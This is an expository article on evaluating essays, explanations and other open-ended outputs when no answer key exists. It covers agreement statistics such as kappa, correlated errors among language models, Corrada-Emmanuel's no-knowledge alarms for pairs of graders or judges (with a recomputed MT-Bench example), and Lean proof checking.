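# Evaluating essays, explanations and other open-ended outputs that label-based consistency methods cannot grade

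## Labels, open-ended answers and evaluation without an answer key

Evaluating an expert usually means comparing the expert's answers with a list of correct ones. An expert here is any person or model whose outputs someone wants to assess, such as a doctor, a student or a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text). Without a list of correct answers, some methods can still reveal something about experts from how often the experts give each answer and where they disagree. These methods suit multiple-choice tests and other tasks with a fixed set of answers. Essays, explanations and reports need other methods because they have no such set.

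Suppose a test describes a patient with sudden chest pain and asks two doctors what is wrong. One version offers four diagnoses, A to D. Another asks for a page that names the diagnosis and explains it.

In the four-option version, a grader who knows no medicine can still count how often each doctor chose each letter over a hundred questions, and on how many questions the two doctors chose the same letter. The letters are labels. A label is one of a fixed, finite set of permitted answers. A grader who also has the answer key, which gives the correct label for every question, can count each doctor's correct answers and calculate label accuracy. A doctor's accuracy on label B, for example, is the share of questions whose correct label is B that the doctor answered with B.

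The grader can learn almost nothing by counting identical answers on the two pages, because the doctors will almost never write the same page, whether or not they agree. One may write "heart attack" and the other "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing. Or both may name the same disease but give reasons that contradict each other. Each page is an open-ended output, a text or other product with no fixed set of possible answers.

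Short free-text answers fall between multiple-choice letters and long-form text. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) treats them as a separate category because a drug dose, for example, can take endlessly many values but is still easy to check against the right one, whereas sentences and paragraphs in quite different styles may all be correct. Two studies measured the effect of removing only the answer options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve language models the same 2,576 medical exam questions in both formats, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a smaller drop, from 76.9% to 57.0%, for seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases.

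Neither study could score the free answers by string matching alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model decide whether each answer meant the same as the recorded one. Fang and colleagues had a model pick which of the original options each free-text diagnosis described, without seeing which option was correct, which turned the text back into a label. A high score on labels is therefore weak evidence of ability without them. But both studies still had an answer key of short correct answers, such as the name of a disease. Explanations cannot be graded against such a key, because there is no single correct way to write one.

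Open-ended outputs need a grader, which is any person or model that assesses an output. A language model in that role is called a judge. Graders often work by pairwise comparison, in which they pick the better of two outputs or call a tie. Or they use a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, such as "names the diagnosis" or "explains why the pain is not from the lungs". *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business executives' decisions, had expert graders rank the outputs by preference, score them on a rubric and go through a checklist. All of these methods are forms of black-box evaluation, which uses only an expert's outputs and not the expert's inner workings, and is almost the only option when the expert is a human doctor.

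### Three senses of consistency

Methods that work without an answer key rely on consistency, the compatibility of answers with one another. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no common definition of the term. Some authors defined it to fit their own study, and others left it undefined. To evaluate experts, we need to distinguish three senses of the term.

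Consistency between experts means that different experts give compatible answers to the same question. If two doctors both choose B, it is natural to trust B more, but how much more depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. Language models often do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both missed a question picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard and 42% on another, at least about double the baseline rate. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option even more often, 87% of the time on average. In that study, a majority vote among fifteen models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen had the right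 answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Consistency between repeated answers is measured by asking one expert the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students on a graduate course drew 50 answers to each question from models of the GPT-4.1 family. On a four-option test of graduate-level science, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Agreement still correlated with correctness, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 across the twelve combinations of model, prompt and test.

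The problem also affects models that reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, using two models whose reasoning can be switched on or off while everything else stays the same. The chance rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall benefit of majority voting.

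Answers to related questions can be checked for logical consistency. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the forecaster must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. The general check uses a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds for the questions, Q must hold for the true answers. If an expert's answers to such questions break Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which.

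Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling does not change either side's chances. But the engine's scores for equivalent boards, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of 200,000 positions. An engine that called every position a draw would pass this check, so passing it would have proved little.

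The literature adds to the confusion by using "self-consistency" in different senses. Ding and Althoubi use it to mean agreement across repeated answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, uses it to mean any required relation between a model's behaviors, including the relation between what a model does and how it describes itself.

An answer is correct if it matches the truth, whether or not it is consistent with other answers. Novikova and colleagues write that a model "may be internally consistent but factually incorrect", so agreement among answers does not prove that any of them is right. Disagreement does prove that at least one answer is wrong when a question has exactly one right label. For open-ended outputs it is weaker evidence of a mistake, because two different essays on the same question can both be good.

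### Measuring agreement between graders

Agreement is how often, or how closely, graders give the same assessment. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which they match, but it can be misleading. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 essays.

| | Grader 2 passes | Grader 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Grader 1 fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
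| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The graders match on 85 + 5 = 90 essays, so raw agreement is 90%. But each of them passes nine essays in ten, and two people who handed out passes at that rate without reading a word would also match most of the time. Both would pass an essay with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes chance agreement 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room, between chance and perfection, that the graders actually covered:

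κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The two graders disagreed on 10% of the essays, compared with the 18% expected by chance, so they disagreed a little over half as often as chance would predict. They agreed poorly on which essays should fail. At least one grader failed 15 essays, but both graders failed only 5 of those.

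Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on the graders. If the two graders had both passed 45 essays, both failed 45 and split on the same 10, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures because kappa can be low for judges who nearly always match when almost every verdict is "no". When there are several labels to choose from, chance matches are rarer, so kappa can be relatively high even when raw agreement is lower. Two physicians who reviewed 70 of the free-text diagnoses for Fang and colleagues agreed on 84.6% of them, compared with 90% for the hypothetical essay graders, and had a kappa of 0.75.

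*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains two other statistics that are common in studies of open-ended work. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea behind kappa to any number of graders, to missing grades, and to scales on which a small difference between grades counts as less disagreement than a large one. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement), which is 0.45 for the essay table. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. It equals the variance due to real differences between items divided by the total variance, which also includes differences between graders and random error.

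An ordinary correlation ignores a constant gap between graders, unlike the intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement. James points out that two graders can be perfectly correlated even if one always marks ten points below the other. Even by this more lenient measure, the experts in *EuroExec* did not agree closely, with a correlation between evaluators of 0.29 for rubric scores and 0.52 for the checklist.

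The choice of statistic, and of what to count, can change how reliable a panel of graders appears. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts marked whether answers to biomedical questions stated particular claims. Cohen's kappa between two experts averaged 0.48, and alpha was 0.53 on whether a claim was stated, both below the minimums the evaluators had set in advance. The experts' intraclass correlation on the score for a whole answer was higher, at 0.74, probably because disagreements over single claims partly average out when the claims are added up. None of these statistics measures whether the grades are correct, since two graders who both reward length will agree very well about which essays are best.

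### The limit of label counts

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops a logic for working out which scores are possible for experts, given only counts of the labels they chose. According to the paper, this logic cannot evaluate experts whose answers are not limited to a finite set of choices, but it can evaluate the judges of those experts.

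Both parts of the statement follow from the logic's input, which is a tally of the experts' answers. Two experts who choose among three labels can answer a question in only nine combinations, so nine running totals record everything about where they agreed and differed. Essays cannot be tallied this way because every essay is a new answer. However, a judge who compares two essays returns a, b or tie, and those verdicts can be tallied whatever the length of the essays. The logic then limits how accurate the judge can be. It does not grade the essays, but a reader who knows that a judge must often be wrong has reason to discount that judge's verdicts.

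This matters most when nobody can supply an answer key. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, September 2025) gives two reasons why the key might be missing. The first is that people could grade the outputs, but there is no time or money for a panel of graders. RAND, the American research organisation, likewise describes crude automatic metrics and expensive human grading as the usual bottleneck in evaluating language models on open-ended tasks, and has tested five ways of building model graders on argumentative essays and other work. The second reason is that the expert knows more than anyone available to do the grading. For example, a person watching two chess engines play can see which one won but may not be able to tell which move was the mistake.

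When expert grading is possible but expensive, an evaluator can pay for a small sample of grades and check a judge against it. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this by having an independent expert review 50 of their judge's verdicts, and the expert agreed with 49. If no one knows the correct grades, the evaluator can't get such a sample and has only the outputs and their consistency to go on.

There may also be no correct key to find. In MT-Bench, a public collection of paired chatbot answers with verdicts from human experts, the experts agreed with one another about 80% of the time, and Corrada-Emmanuel states that logic cannot establish whether a test has a valid key. Appointing a judge does not end the search for a key, because the judge needs evaluating too, and so does whoever evaluates the judge. But the task gets simpler at each step. A judge of essays has to read them, while whoever checks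 the judge may have only a column of verdicts to examine, each marked a, b or tie.

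## What disagreement proves when answers are labels

If two experts give different answers to a question on a multiple-choice test, at least one answer is wrong, so they cannot both have a perfect score. If they agree on every question, we can conclude only that they have the same score, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel builds a logic of evaluation on this difference between what disagreement and agreement prove.

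The number of disagreements matters too, because each one means at least one of the two experts made a mistake. If two doctors differ on 20 of 100 questions, they made at least 20 mistakes between them, so at least one of them scored 90 or less. In general, the rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) includes this inequality for pairs of classifiers, programs that assign labels to items.

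*Co-Validation*, by Madani, Pennock and Flake, studies pairs of classifiers that the same method trained on separate data. If such classifiers differ on 20% of items on average, the method's average error must be at least 11.3%. But low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error. A program that gives every item the same label always agrees with its copies, however many of those labels are wrong.

### Counting the evaluations that remain possible

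In Corrada-Emmanuel's logic, an evaluation consists of the number of items with each correct label and the number of those that the expert labelled correctly. Take a test of 10 items, each with the correct label a or b. Let A and B be the numbers of a items and b items, and let u and v be the numbers of each that the expert got right.

Before anyone sees the expert's answers, u can be any number from 0 to A and v any number from 0 to B, so there are (A + 1)(B + 1) possible evaluations for each way of dividing the 10 items between the labels. Adding these up from A = 0 to A = 10 gives 286 possible evaluations. For a test of n items, the total is (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6.

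Suppose the expert gave answer a 4 times and answer b 6 times. Then u is at most 4 and v is at most 6, which leaves 210 evaluations. One passage of Corrada-Emmanuel's paper gives these two totals as 285 and 235, but a recount gives 286 and 210, which match the figures elsewhere in the paper.

The answers must also add up, and this excludes far more.

| | Expert answered a | Expert answered b | Total |
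|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label is a | u | A − u | A |
| Correct label is b | B − v | v | B |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The columns of the table give two equations:

u + (B − v) = 4

v + (A − u) = 6

The proof is that whenever the expert answered a, the correct label was either a or b, so the right and wrong a's add up to 4. Likewise, the right and wrong b's add up to 6. Corrada-Emmanuel calls such equations axioms because they hold for every finite test, whatever its subject. Here either equation implies the other, since A + B = 10. With three labels, the table has three rows and three columns, and only two of the three equations are independent.

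In the evaluations that satisfy the equations, u can be any integer from 0 to 4 and v any integer from 0 to 6. The second equation then fixes A at u + 6 − v, so 5 × 7 = 35 of the original 286 evaluations remain.

One excluded evaluation has 3 correct a's, 1 correct b and 7 items whose correct label is a. These numbers are within both upper limits, but they are inconsistent. If only 1 of the 6 b's was correct, the other 5 were given to items whose correct label is a. Adding the 3 correct a's makes 8 such items, not 7. With 2 correct a's, the total would be 7.

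The 35 evaluations still include a perfect score, if the correct label is a for 4 items and b for 6, and a score of zero, if it is a for 6 items and b for 4. One expert's label counts can never exclude either score. A second expert helps because both took the same test, so the same values of A and B must fit both sets of answers.

### An alarm for pairs of graders

A user of the logic sets a minimum accuracy, such as "better than 50% on every label". A computer then checks whether both graders could meet it under each possible division of the items among the labels. If no division allows both to meet it, at least one of them has failed. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this a no-knowledge alarm, and it is never false as long as the test has a correct answer key.

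A simple bound gives nearly the same result by hand. A grader cannot be right about label a more often than the grader chooses a. For each label, take the smaller of the two graders' counts and call it m. If K items have that correct label and both graders are right on more than a share x of them, then xK must be less than m. Adding this up over all the labels, x times the number of items must be less than the sum of the smaller counts:

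x < (sum of the smaller counts) / (number of items)

The exact limit can be slightly lower because items come in whole numbers.

Examples from Corrada-Emmanuel's software package, NTQR, agree with the bound. In NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, one classifier labels 2 of 10 items a and 8 b, while another labels 8 a and 2 b. Each classifier's smaller count is 2, and together these make up 40% of the items, so the two classifiers cannot both be better than 50% on both labels. The software reaches the same result by checking all eleven possible divisions of the items between a and b.

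In a three-label example, two classifiers label 10 items with counts of (5, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 5). The smaller count for each label is 2, 3 and 2 respectively, so both classifiers can be better than 50% on every label only if the answer key has at most 3 items with the first label, 5 with the second and 3 with the third. Only three of the 66 possible divisions of the 10 items meet this condition. The software finds the same three, so the alarm does not go off.

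*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) tests the alarm on language models used as judges. PaLM 2, a Google model, had answered 281 arithmetic problems, and three other models marked each answer correct or incorrect. According to the answer key, which the alarm does not use, 237 of the answers were incorrect and 44 were correct.

| Judge | Marked incorrect | Marked correct | Accuracy on incorrect answers | Accuracy on correct answers |
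|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 135 | 57% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 254 | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 47 | 89% | 48% |

The smaller counts are 27 for Mistral Large and 47 for GPT-4 Turbo. They total 74, or 26% of 281, so the alarm goes off at 50%. The accuracies in the table confirm the alarm, and in fact both judges fail the requirement.

The other two pairs do not set off the alarm, because their smaller counts add up to 58% and 69% of the items. The lack of an alarm is no evidence that both judges in a pair are good, since one of these pairs is Claude Haiku and Mistral Large, and Mistral Large recognised only 11% of the incorrect answers.

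Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note that outside knowledge about the answer key can help. Suppose an evaluator knew that PaLM 2 got at least 54 problems wrong. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers incorrect, so it could have caught at most half of the errors, which would prove without a second judge that it fails the requirement.

### The 25 MT-Bench comparisons

Corrada-Emmanuel's main example uses MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers. In 269 comparisons, at least two human experts had voted on which answer was better. The test used the 25 of these that both the dataset's creators and GPT-4 had also graded.

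| | a | b | tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Smaller count | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The September 2025 paper by Corrada-Emmanuel swaps the names of the two graders when it gives these counts. The swap does not affect the alarm, which treats both graders alike.

There are 351 ways to divide 25 items among three labels. Suppose the answer key had 8 a's, 9 b's and 8 ties. GPT-4 called only 3 ties, so it could be right on at most 3 of the 8, which is less than 50%. The alarm goes off only if, under each of the 351 divisions, at least one grader fails in this way. The September paper reports that this happens at a threshold of 50%, and Corrada-Emmanuel's other paper reports it for any threshold above 46%.

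The smaller counts don't support either claim. They add up to 4 + 10 + 3 = 17, which is 68% of 25. So the two graders cannot both be better than 68% on every label, but this doesn't rule out both being well above 46%.

One answer key on which both graders score above 46% on every label is enough to refute the claim. The September paper reports how often each combination of verdicts occurred, and such a key can be constructed from those counts.

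| Authors' verdict | GPT-4's verdict | Number of comparisons | Correct label in the constructed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a |
| a | b | 2 | a |
| tie | a | 1 | a |
| b | b | 10 | b |
| tie | b | 6 | b for five, tie for one |
| tie | tie | 3 | tie |

This key has 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties. The authors are right on 5 of the 6 a's, 10 of the 15 b's and all 4 ties. GPT-4 is right on 4 of the 6 a's, all 15 b's and 3 of the 4 ties. Both graders are therefore right on at least two thirds of the items with each label. The method is still valid, but the printed threshold of 46% is wrong.

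The correct threshold is two thirds. For both graders to exceed it on every label, the answer key could have at most 5 a's, 14 b's and 4 ties, which makes only 23 items. The alarm therefore goes off if the user requires more than two thirds, but not at any lower threshold.

Corrada-Emmanuel also lists the 25 verdicts individually, and in that list GPT-4 has 5 a's, 18 b's and 2 ties. The smaller counts still add up to 17. If the answer key has 6 a's, 16 b's and 3 ties, both graders can still reach 62.5% on every label, so the 46% claim fails on these counts too.

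The graders did badly against the human experts' combined vote. The authors matched it on only one of the four items it labeled "a", and GPT-4 matched it on at most one of the seven it labeled ties. An alarm set at 50% would have been right about both graders, but nobody could have proved that from their disagreements alone.

A separate requirement for each label may also not make sense here, because in a pairwise comparison a and b mean only the first and second answer, and swapping the order of the answers swaps the labels. NTQR's *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations* recommends a requirement on the total score instead for graders of other AI systems. The authors and GPT-4 disagreed on 9 of the 25 comparisons, so they made at least 9 mistakes between them. At least one of them therefore made 5 or more mistakes and scored at most 20 out of 25, or 80%.

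### Counting combinations of verdicts

The alarms so far use only how often each grader chose each label, so they miss disagreements that cancel out in the totals. Corrada-Emmanuel describes two judges who each label 10 items "a" and 10 items "tie", but never give the same verdict on the same item. Their label counts are identical, so the smaller count for each label adds up to 100% of the items and the alarm does not go off.

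Pair counts record how often each combination of verdicts occurred. If they show that two judges never gave the same verdict, at most one judge can be right on any item. If both were right on more than half of the items with a given correct label, they would both be right on at least one of the same items, and would therefore have agreed on it. So the judges cannot both be more than 50% accurate on any label in the answer key.

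Pair counts have their own equations, which are also proved by adding up cases. With two labels, for example, the items that both graders called a are the a's that both got right plus the b's that both got wrong. These equations can exclude more evaluations, but they can't bring back any that one grader's counts have already excluded. In the MT-Bench example, they don't lower the limit of two thirds, because the constructed key already fits the pair counts.

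Computation grows quickly with the number of graders and labels. Three graders with three labels can answer an item in 27 ways. According to NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, listing every remaining evaluation is impractical, but an alarm does not need the whole list. The alarm can be written as a linear programming problem, a standard type of optimisation, which a computer can solve in less than a second.

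### The agreement equations that came before

Corrada-Emmanuel credits the first equations of this kind to the computer scientist Emmanouil Platanios. In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, considered classifiers that choose between two labels. Two such classifiers agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of the items, then:

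agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

The disagreement rate is therefore e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂. If each classifier is wrong on 30% of the items, they disagree on 60% of the items when they share no errors and on none when they share all of them. An evaluator who sees only the disagreement rate cannot tell how many errors the classifiers share.

Adding classifiers gives more equations, but never enough to solve for the error rates. Three classifiers give four agreement rates, one for each pair and one for all three, but there are seven unknown error rates. Platanios and colleagues made the equations solvable by adding assumptions. If the three classifiers make independent errors and are all better than chance, the agreement rates determine each one's error rate exactly. The second assumption is needed because swapping every right answer for a wrong one, and every wrong answer for a right one, would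 leave the agreement rates unchanged.

Platanios and colleagues also handled dependent errors by choosing the solution in which the errors are as independent as possible. In tests on two data sets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. Corrada-Emmanuel's logic doesn't rely on these assumptions, but it gives only a set of possible accuracies, whereas such statistical methods estimate each grader's accuracy.

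Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call the exact solution for independent classifiers incorrect because they disagree with its definition of independence. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 40% of the a's and none of the b's, and the test has equal numbers of a's and b's. Each classifier has an overall error rate of 20%. If their errors on the a's are independent, both are wrong on 16% of the a's, or 8% of the test. The 2014 formula multiplies the overall error rates and gets 4%. It is correct if errors are independent over the whole test, as Platanios and colleagues assumed, but that assumption can fail when one label is harder than the other.

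*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) later applied the same idea to related questions, using logical constraints between labels, such as a rule that an item can belong to only one of several classes. If the classifiers' answers break such a rule, at least one answer is wrong. The consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues ran on a chess engine work in much the same way.

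### Using the logic on human answer keys

Answer keys for pairwise comparisons usually come from human experts, who also disagree. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes reversing the logic by assuming that a correct key exists and asking how accurate the experts who produced the published key could have been.

If two experts grade the same items and agree on 80% of them, about the rate in MT-Bench, at least one of them is wrong on each of the other 20%. The less accurate expert is therefore right on at most 90% of all the items. Both could be less accurate than that, because they could also be wrong on items where they agree.

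Larger panels can give a stricter limit. At most one answer to each item can be right, so the panel's average accuracy cannot exceed the average share of experts who give the most common answer. If five experts split three to two on every item, their average accuracy is at most 60%. Applying the two-expert argument to each pair would give a looser limit of 70%, because 40% of the pairs agree.

Corrada-Emmanuel argues that studies whose answer keys come from disagreeing experts should be required to report such a limit on the experts' accuracy. An agreement rate on its own is hard to interpret. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluate 21 newer judges on MT-Bench and two other test sets, and warn that raw agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad. A limit on accuracy at least shows how accurate the experts could have been if everything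 they agreed on was correct.

With this logic, we can also treat a published answer key as one more grader. In the MT-Bench example, the human experts' combined vote had 4 a's, 14 b's and 7 ties. If we add it as a third grader, the smallest counts for a, b and tie are still 4, 10 and 3. Based on label counts alone, all three graders could then be at least two thirds right on every label of some unknown key. But if we treat the experts' vote as the key, the authors and GPT-4 are each less than 50% right on at least one label. We cannot use the logic to decide which view is right.

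### What the alarms cannot detect

An alarm shows that at least one grader has failed but does not identify which one. For example, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo both graded 281 answers from PaLM 2. If all the answers had been incorrect, Mistral Large would have been right on 10% of them and GPT-4 Turbo on 83%. If all had been correct, Mistral Large would have been right on 90% and GPT-4 Turbo on 17%. At least one of the two fails under every possible answer key, but which one fails depends on the key.

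Disagreement among graders cannot reveal errors that they all share. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general version of this for AI agents that select items for a human expert to check. They assume that the agents rely on a shared representation, so anything missing from it is missing for all of them. The agents' outputs then look the same whether or not the representation matches the truth, so no statistic of those outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Adding more agents of the same kind doesn't help.

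In their example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference. Human experts would accept 60% of these, but the selections alone are equally consistent with 0% or 100%. To find out how many good papers the AI reviewers missed, the conference needs human verdicts on a random sample of the 800 they did not select. Checking 192 of these is enough to estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. The sample size does not depend on the number of AI reviewers.

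An evaluator could likewise check some of the verdicts on which two judges agree, provided that someone can recognise a correct one.

The logic also cannot show that a test is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. Two judges who both reward length may agree closely enough not to trigger the alarm. And if a test forces two graders to choose between essays that are equally good in different ways, the graders can disagree without either making a mistake.

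## Which tasks break the assumptions of label-based methods

If two doctors choose different letters for the same multiple-choice question, at least one of them is wrong. This step from disagreement to error seems too obvious to need defending, but it relies on four premises:

1. Someone can decide whether two answers are the same.
2. Each item has at most one correct answer.
3. An answer is either right or wrong, and not merely better or worse than another.
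4. A valid answer key exists, even if nobody knows it.

A well-made multiple-choice test satisfies all four assumptions. But if an examiner asks whether voting should be compulsory, two students can both write good essays, one in favour and one against.

Premise 1 is easy to apply here, since the essays clearly defend opposite theses. It would be harder to apply if both students supported compulsory voting, one because it raises turnout among the poor and the other because voting is a civic duty. Their answers would be the same if the examiner compared conclusions, but not if the examiner compared reasons.

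Premise 2 fails because the task is to argue well, which a student can do on either side, so the examiner can give both essays top marks. Even if the question has only one true answer, a label-based method would evaluate only each essay's thesis, "yes" or "no", and whether the thesis is true doesn't determine how well the student argued for it.

Premise 3 fails too, because essay quality is a matter of degree. The examiner can fix this by setting a pass mark and counting every essay above it as right. But both essays can pass, so premise 2 still fails.

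Under premise 4, an answer key for essays would have to record the mark each essay deserves. Two careful examiners may give the same essay different marks, and neither may be able to show that the other made a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel's logic cannot determine whether a deserved mark exists, so a reader who isn't sure the test has a valid key may suspect the test instead of the graders when an alarm is raised.

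### Why finiteness is not the obstacle

Corrada-Emmanuel limits the logic to experts who choose from a finite set of answers, but a finite set is not enough to make the logic work for essays. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) studies a different way to evaluate answers without a key, and its proofs also assume a finite set of possible answers. One of its examples is the set of all strings of fewer than 1,024 ASCII characters. The number of such strings has 2,156 digits, but the set is finite, so in principle every short English essay is already a label.

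Treating each distinct text as a label gives absurd results for essays. Suppose two students write short essays on ten questions, and no text by one is identical to any text by the other. For every label, the smaller of their two counts is zero, so the alarm goes off at any threshold, however good the essays are. The arithmetic is correct, but the method assumes that each question has a single correct string.

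Disagreement still proves that someone is wrong when a task has infinitely many possible answers, as long as only one is right. Suppose three solvers work on ten mathematics problems, each with a unique answer that could be any whole number, and they give three different answers to every problem. At most one answer per problem can be right, so at most 10 of the 30 answers are right and the solvers' mean accuracy is at most one third. This bound is a deduction from the premises, not a published result, although it uses the same counting as the limit on panels of experts who choose labels.

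The limit applies to total scores. Accuracy on each label would mean little here, because the answer 7 to one problem is unrelated to the answer 7 to another. Corrada-Emmanuel makes a similar point about multiple-choice exams, where the letter b can stand for something different in every question. The number of questions whose correct answer is b still helps in calculating which total scores are possible, though it is of no interest in itself.

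The solvers' answers also show why premise 1 matters. If the three solvers write 1/2, 0.5 and sin 30°, a program that compares strings will count them as three different answers, at most one of which can be right, even though they are all equal. Wrongly treating two different answers as the same does less harm, because the limit on accuracy becomes looser but remains true. An evaluator who is unsure should therefore count two answers as the same, including when using methods that group longer answers by meaning.

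Premise 2 can be relaxed to allow a few right answers. "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" has four: 11, 13, 17 and 19. Three solvers who give three different answers may all be right, but if five solvers give five different answers, at least one is wrong. In general, if a question has k right answers and solvers give more than k different answers, at least one is wrong. No class of students will ever write more essays on compulsory voting than there are possible good ones, so counting different essays cannot show that any of them is bad.

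### Sorting tasks by the premise they break

| Task | Example | Premises in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | Naming the disease that causes a patient's chest pain | 1 | "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are different strings |
| Code and formal proofs | Writing a program that sorts a list | 2 | Many different programs sort correctly |
| Explanations of a model's own reasoning | Explaining why the model rejected a loan application | 2 | Two models may have had different reasons |
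| Multi-claim reports | Describing a company's finances | 2 and 3 | Good reports can cover different facts, and one report can be partly right |
| Essays | Arguing for or against compulsory voting | 2, 3 and perhaps 4 | Opposite essays can both be good, to different degrees |
| Strategic advice with unknown outcomes | Advising a company whether to enter a market | 4 | Nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out |
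| Literary and moral judgement | Choosing the better of two poems | 4 | Informed readers may differ without anyone being mistaken |

The last two examples have outputs that look like labels. An adviser who answers only "enter" or "don't enter" satisfies premise 1, but premises 2 and 3 can still fail. Restricting experts to fixed options makes their answers easy to count without providing a correct answer to compare them with. The company can choose only one option, so if it enters the market and loses money, it still does not know whether staying out would have been better. Sound advice can also lead to a loss through bad luck.

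The assumptions of label-based methods can hold for single claims in a report even though they fail for the report as a whole. Two reports on a company may differ in almost every sentence without conflicting if one covers its debts and the other its sales. But if one puts last year's sales at $40 million and the other at $60 million, at least one figure is wrong.

Explanations of a model's own reasoning are unusual because two models given the same question are explaining different things. One model may have rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income and another because of the address. Accurate explanations would then differ, so a difference between them doesn't indicate an error. But if one model gives two contradictory explanations of the same decision, at least one must be wrong.

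### Proofs that a computer can check

A theorem can have many correct proofs, so formal proofs break premise 2. Yet evaluators can grade them more reliably than almost any other long text, because a program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from earlier steps and accepted rules, without comparing one expert's proof with another's. In Lean, a widely used checker, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as computer code, and Lean accepts or rejects the whole proof, even if it is thousands or millions of lines long. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal theorem is proved, but it may reject a proof that has only a small gap.

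On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups of results and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without a formal version. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error.

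None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. We would expect this if formal checking prevents such errors, but it is weak evidence, because 55% of the 722 papers had no code. Three papers chosen at random would all lack code about one time in six.

Lean's verdict also applies only to the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Xena gives a few lines of Lean code that seem to state this theorem for all natural numbers, but the formal statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the code as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

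People would probably notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the code handled 0 correctly but accidentally required a and b to be equal. Lean would then accept a short proof based on the fact that the nth root of 2 is irrational, and a careless reader could mistake it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

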